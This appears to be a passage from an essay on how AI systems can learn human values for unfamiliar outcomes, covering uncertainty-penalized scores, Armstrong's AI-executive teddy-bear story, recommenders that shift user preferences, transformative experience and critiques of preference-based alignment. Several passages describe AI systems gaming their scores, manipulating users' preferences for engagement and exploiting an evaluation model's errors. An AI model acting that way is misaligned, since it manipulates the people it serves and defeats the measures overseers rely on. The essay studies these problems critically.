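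Recommender systems have a version of the same problem, because the people who make the items can search for whatever the score overvalues. If a video service rewards clicks, some creators will discover that misleading thumbnails get more clicks than better videos do. But the service can usually recover, because viewers leave early or complain and the company changes the score. Yang and colleagues could have stopped training at step 240, but only because they had a stronger judge that showed when to stop. For an outcome nobody has experienced, there may be no better judge than the model itself.

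One safeguard is to reduce each score according to how uncertain it is. In the example above, the best estimate of a design's true value is its score divided by $1 + \sigma^2$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the error. This lowers the unfamiliar design's score from 16.5 to 0.6 and the familiar design's from 4.6 to 2.3, so the system would pick the familiar one. However, this works only if $\sigma$ reflects the larger errors for unfamiliar designs. If the system used a $\sigma$ of 1 for both groups, it would estimate the unfamiliar design's value at 8.3 and still pick it.

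### When people have no settled judgement

A user's rating of a film they haven't seen yet is something definite to predict, because they will watch the film and give it some number of stars. With unprecedented outcomes, there may be no definite judgement to predict, because people's concepts aren't enough to determine what they should think.

Stuart Armstrong illustrates this with a story about an AI chief executive. Its developers have trained it to maximize the company's share price, using examples of good and bad business decisions, and have prevented the obvious disasters, such as hacking the stock ticker. The AI turns the company over to making semi-sentient teddy bears, grown partly from cloned human brain tissue, which serve as companions and personal assistants. It hands out prototypes at the annual shareholder meeting. The public is appalled, the government bans further production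 and the company closes for good. But the shareholders now own the only such teddies in existence, as the AI had planned from the start. The teddies are good listeners, bring their owners prestige and manage their social media so well that the owners become more popular.

Armstrong designed the story to be neither clearly good nor clearly terrible, and expects most readers to feel that they need more time and information. The first surprise in the story is that the AI has benefited the shareholders while driving the share price to zero. This is strange, but we can at least try to compare what the teddies are worth to their owners with what the shares were worth. The second surprise is moral. To decide whether it was wrong to make the teddies, people have to compare them with things they have already judged, such as pets, servants or the medical use of human tissue. Armstrong acknowledges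 that their conclusion may depend on which comparison they think of first and on how they heard the story.

A survey could ask half its respondents to compare the teddies with pets and the other half to compare them with servants. If 70% of the first half and 30% of the second approve, an AI system that predicts 50% approval has averaged over two ways of asking the question, and its prediction doesn't describe what either group thinks.

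People's answers to more ordinary questions also depend on how we ask. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews decades of research on this. For example, people are more likely to favour a medical treatment when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, even if the numbers are equivalent. Their preferences can also change depending on whether they choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. Films and teddies are therefore not completely different. But once Joe has watched a film, he usually knows whether he liked it, whereas someone who has lived with a teddy for a year might still not know whether it was right to make it.

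Armstrong's own reply is that people can still extend their values in "non-stupid" ways. They may disagree about the teddies, but they rarely conclude that they should hack the stock ticker. On this view, an AI system needs to learn how people extend their values well enough to avoid conclusions that hardly anyone would reach by any line of reasoning, but it doesn't need to find the one correct judgement.

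This is a more achievable goal, and we could test progress by describing the same outcome in several ways and checking whether a system can predict the range of people's answers. But the evidence that human extrapolation is safe comes from people with human powers, who usually have time to notice a mistake. Armstrong also concedes that people are more likely than AI systems to reach actively evil conclusions.

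A powerful system also can't always stay away from unclear cases. Armstrong imagines an AI founding an ordinary company that hires someone who then spends the salary on making teddies. The AI could avoid this by not hiring that person, but that has a downside, and the AI has to decide whether avoiding the teddies is worth it. An AI that can foresee enough of the consequences of its actions would face choices like this all the time.

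### Options that change people's preferences

De Font-Reaulx defines a value by how a person would judge an outcome when they encountered it. This definition works well for a scorpion in the bedroom, but it also gives a high value to an option that changes people so that they come to like it, even if it would have horrified them beforehand.

Recommenders may already have an incentive to change people's preferences. Some people's preferences are easier to satisfy than others', perhaps because more content suits them or because their choices are more predictable. A system that maximizes engagement over a long period can therefore increase it by making people's preferences easier to satisfy.

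*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this with simulated users. Each user's preference was a direction on a circle, and everyone started near 130 degrees. At two other points on the circle, users chose less randomly, which made them easier to please. Users also tended to drift towards preferences they expected to be easy to satisfy. The paper compared a short-sighted recommender, which tried to please users at each step, with one trained to maximize engagement over time.

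They rated the chosen items against three sets of preferences: those users had by then, those users started with, and those users would have developed if a recommender had shown them items at random. They used the last set to approximate how people's preferences would change without any steering.

| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Original preferences | Preferences after random recommendations |
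|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, penalized for shifting preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender was the best of the three by the usual standard but the worst by the users' original preferences, under which the items they ended up choosing had slightly negative value. Adding the other two standards to its objective reduced engagement somewhat but greatly improved its score on both.

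Carroll and colleagues built a setting in which manipulation would be rewarded, so their experiment shows that the incentive can exist, but not how strong it is on real services. They also tested whether a company could predict such shifts from ordinary records of what users saw and chose. A model trained on such records ranked the recommenders correctly but overrated the most harmful one, a long-term recommender trained against the model without a penalty. The model estimated this recommender's total across the three standards at 7.17, when the true total was 3.36. We would expect an overestimate like this if the recommender had learned to exploit the model's errors.

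*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment that randomly assigned active American users of the social network X to either an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Switching people from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased their engagement and moved their political opinions in a conservative direction. According to Nature Asia's *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026), nearly 5,000 people took part, and the effects persisted after users went back to the chronological feed. The likely reason, according to the University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, is that users kept following accounts they had found through the algorithm.

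The experiment found no effect on which party people identified with, and earlier experiments on Meta's platforms found little effect from switching the algorithm off. So a feed can change some opinions within weeks, but we shouldn't conclude that it can change anything about anyone. In the simulation, the algorithm shifted people's opinions because doing so increased engagement, but the experiment doesn't show that this was why opinions changed.

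Judging every option by the preferences people have now would count against much of what we think of as growing up. Russell points out that newborn babies lack the rich preferences of adults, so some changes in preference have to be acceptable. Kanwal and Tran note that schools deliberately try to instil values such as fairness and tolerance. The July 2026 version of *Constructive Alignment* adds that we can't tell a system that respects people's agency from one that succeeds by shaping what they want by looking only at whether their preferences are satisfied.

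As a compromise, Carroll and colleagues list a few kinds of preference change that seem reasonably safe and penalize a recommender for departing from them. They admit that such a list will never be complete, so the method will sometimes penalize harmless changes. They also use random recommendations as an imperfect stand-in for natural change. Random recommendations give people more of whatever the catalogue contains most of, which could itself shift their preferences.

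### Transformative experience

People sometimes have to decide whether to choose an option that they know will change them. In *Transformative Choice*, the philosopher L. A. Paul (2015) argues that we can't rationally decide whether to become a parent based on what we think it would be like for us. Paul calls parenthood a transformative experience. *Familiar transformative experiences* (Randell, 2023) explains that such an experience teaches people what it is like, which they couldn't have learned without having it, and also changes them personally. For Paul, the personal change often includes a change in preferences.

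Paul's argument is roughly that to choose rationally whether to have children based on what the experience would be like, a person has to estimate how good each future would be for them. Someone who has never been a parent doesn't know what being one is like, so they can't make that estimate by imagining it. If parenthood changes what they care about, they also have to decide whether to go by their present preferences or the ones they would have as a parent. Paul's conclusion is limited to decisions made on this basis, so someone could still rationally decide against having children because they can't afford them.

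The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* discusses other cases, such as deciding whether to have surgery that would give you sight or hearing. It also considers love, which can change a person in steps that are each too small to be transformative. This is a problem for dividing an outcome into stages, because people might approve of each stage only after the previous one had slightly changed them, and end up with an outcome they would have rejected at the start.

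One reply to Paul is that we are rarely as ignorant as her argument requires. *Expecting the Unexpected* argues that new experiences resemble familiar ones, so we partly know what they are like. Often we know enough to assign rational probabilities to how desirable we would find them. For example, someone who has looked after a niece for two weeks, slept badly for a month and loved another person for years has some idea of what parenthood would involve.

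This is much like predicting reactions to a new film from its attributes, and it fails in the same way if being a parent has an important quality that no familiar experience has. The reply also focuses on how hard it is to know what an experience is like, and doesn't settle which preferences should count.

We could also ask people who have already been through the change. In the speed-dating experiment, another person's reaction was a better guide than imagination. But Paul's vampire example shows why this may not settle the matter. In *Précis of “Transformative Experience”* (Paul 2019), Dracula offers you the chance to become a vampire, and his charming followers assure you that it is an easy choice. Paul's *Reply to Symposiasts* adds that your gut feeling is that being a vampire would be disgusting, while those who know from experience tell you it is wonderful.

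Suppose that all 100 vampires you ask are delighted that they became vampires. A recommender would confidently predict that you would give the experience five stars afterwards, and it would probably be right. But becoming a vampire may have caused their enthusiasm, and you can't use their ratings to decide whether you should want to become someone who shares it. Asking a thousand more vampires would make the prediction more precise but wouldn't help you make that decision.

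An AI system could at least report separately how it predicts people would judge a change before it happened and years later. If they would approve both times, there is no conflict. If they would object beforehand and approve afterwards, the system has to decide which judgement counts, and more accurate predictions can't settle that.

### What a rating leaves out

A star rating mainly records how much someone liked a film, but values cover more than what people like. Someone may dread visiting a sick friend and still be sure they ought to go. Someone else may love a painting and accept that they must return it because it was stolen.

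*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI systems should not take people's preferences as their basic target. One reason is that a preference only ranks one option above another. It could mean that a person would choose the first option, would enjoy it more, or thinks it is better all things considered. People form preferences by applying richer concepts, such as honesty, beauty or health, that both describe and evaluate things. The paper argues that unless we know the reasons behind a preference, we are unlikely to predict how it extends to new options in a way the person would endorse. De Font-Reaulx reaches a similar conclusion from the example of Miriam's vaccine.

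Using preferences as a stand-in for values seems to be a common mistake. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never defined values and relied heavily on preferences instead.

Another of their objections concerns choices that people can't rank. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of choosing between a democratic country where you risk severe poverty and one where you would be comfortable but have no political freedom. Call these options $A$ and $B$. You may feel unable to say that either is better. If that meant they were exactly equal, then

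$$U(A) = U(B) \quad\text{and}\quad U(B + £100) > U(B)$$

would together imply that $B$ with an extra £100 is better than $A$. A small bribe would settle the question, but most people in this position would still be unsure after the offer. So their two options are not equal, and no single score for each option can represent how they feel.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling decisions in three steps. A person evaluates the options against each value separately, then weighs the values against one another as far as they can in that situation, and then decides. The middle step can leave some options unranked. A system built on this model could show someone that their values conflict, instead of giving them a misleadingly exact score.

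Ratings also leave out the claims that other people have on us. Suppose a company asks users whether they would enjoy a chatbot that can generate copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. Averaging their answers may give a fair estimate of how much they would enjoy the chatbot, but it isn't a good way to decide whether to offer it, because the authors' rights don't depend on how many readers there are. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that the authors might have a veto. Similarly, a company judging whether something is harmful could give more weight to the people it would harm. *Position* (2026), a workshop paper, has a broader objection to averaging preferences. It argues that even coherent preferences that a society accepts as legitimate often lead to dysfunction and collapse.

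As an alternative, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that each AI system follow norms suited to its role, which the people affected would negotiate and agree on. A good assistant, for example, admits that it is unsure what someone wants, leaves hard choices to them, doesn't manipulate their values and refuses to harm others on their behalf. They point out that companies already do something like this when they ask people whether a chatbot's response is helpful or harmless, since the people answering are applying a standard for chatbots, not reporting what would make their own lives go best.

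Relying on norms has an advantage for unprecedented outcomes. An assistant could follow a norm against making irreversible changes without consent, even if it had no idea how people would come to value the result. But norms have a cold-start problem too. An assistant can't apply "Don't harm others" to the semi-sentient teddies until somebody has decided whether they count as others.

Russell offers the best defence of a preference-based approach. Russell thinks a machine's sole objective should be to realize human preferences, but uses "preferences" in a much broader sense that covers complete futures and everything that happens in them. You can prefer a future in which you keep a promise to one in which you break it, even if you enjoy yourself equally in both. You can also prefer a future in which other people get what they are owed. The machine would start out uncertain about people's preferences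 and learn from much more than ratings, including commands, permissions, inaction and the institutions that people have built.

This answers the complaint that preferences are only about liking. It also means many objections apply more to particular methods, such as training a chatbot on quick comparisons between responses, than to the idea that machines should serve people's preferences. It doesn't deal with options that people can't rank, since Russell's framework usually assumes that a person's preferences fit a single reward function. Russell also considers it an open problem how a machine should weigh different people's preferences, including those of people who want to harm others.

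The broad definition doesn't make prediction easier either. Nobody has lived through two complete futures and compared them, so every complete future is a cold item. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly argue that a bare list of comparisons between whole histories of the universe would give little or no guidance in a new situation. To predict how someone would compare two futures, we still have to work from attributes or reasons, and it helps to ask about enjoyment and obligation separately. If a model is trained only on which stories readers enjoy, its training data contains no evidence about what those readers think the authors are owed.
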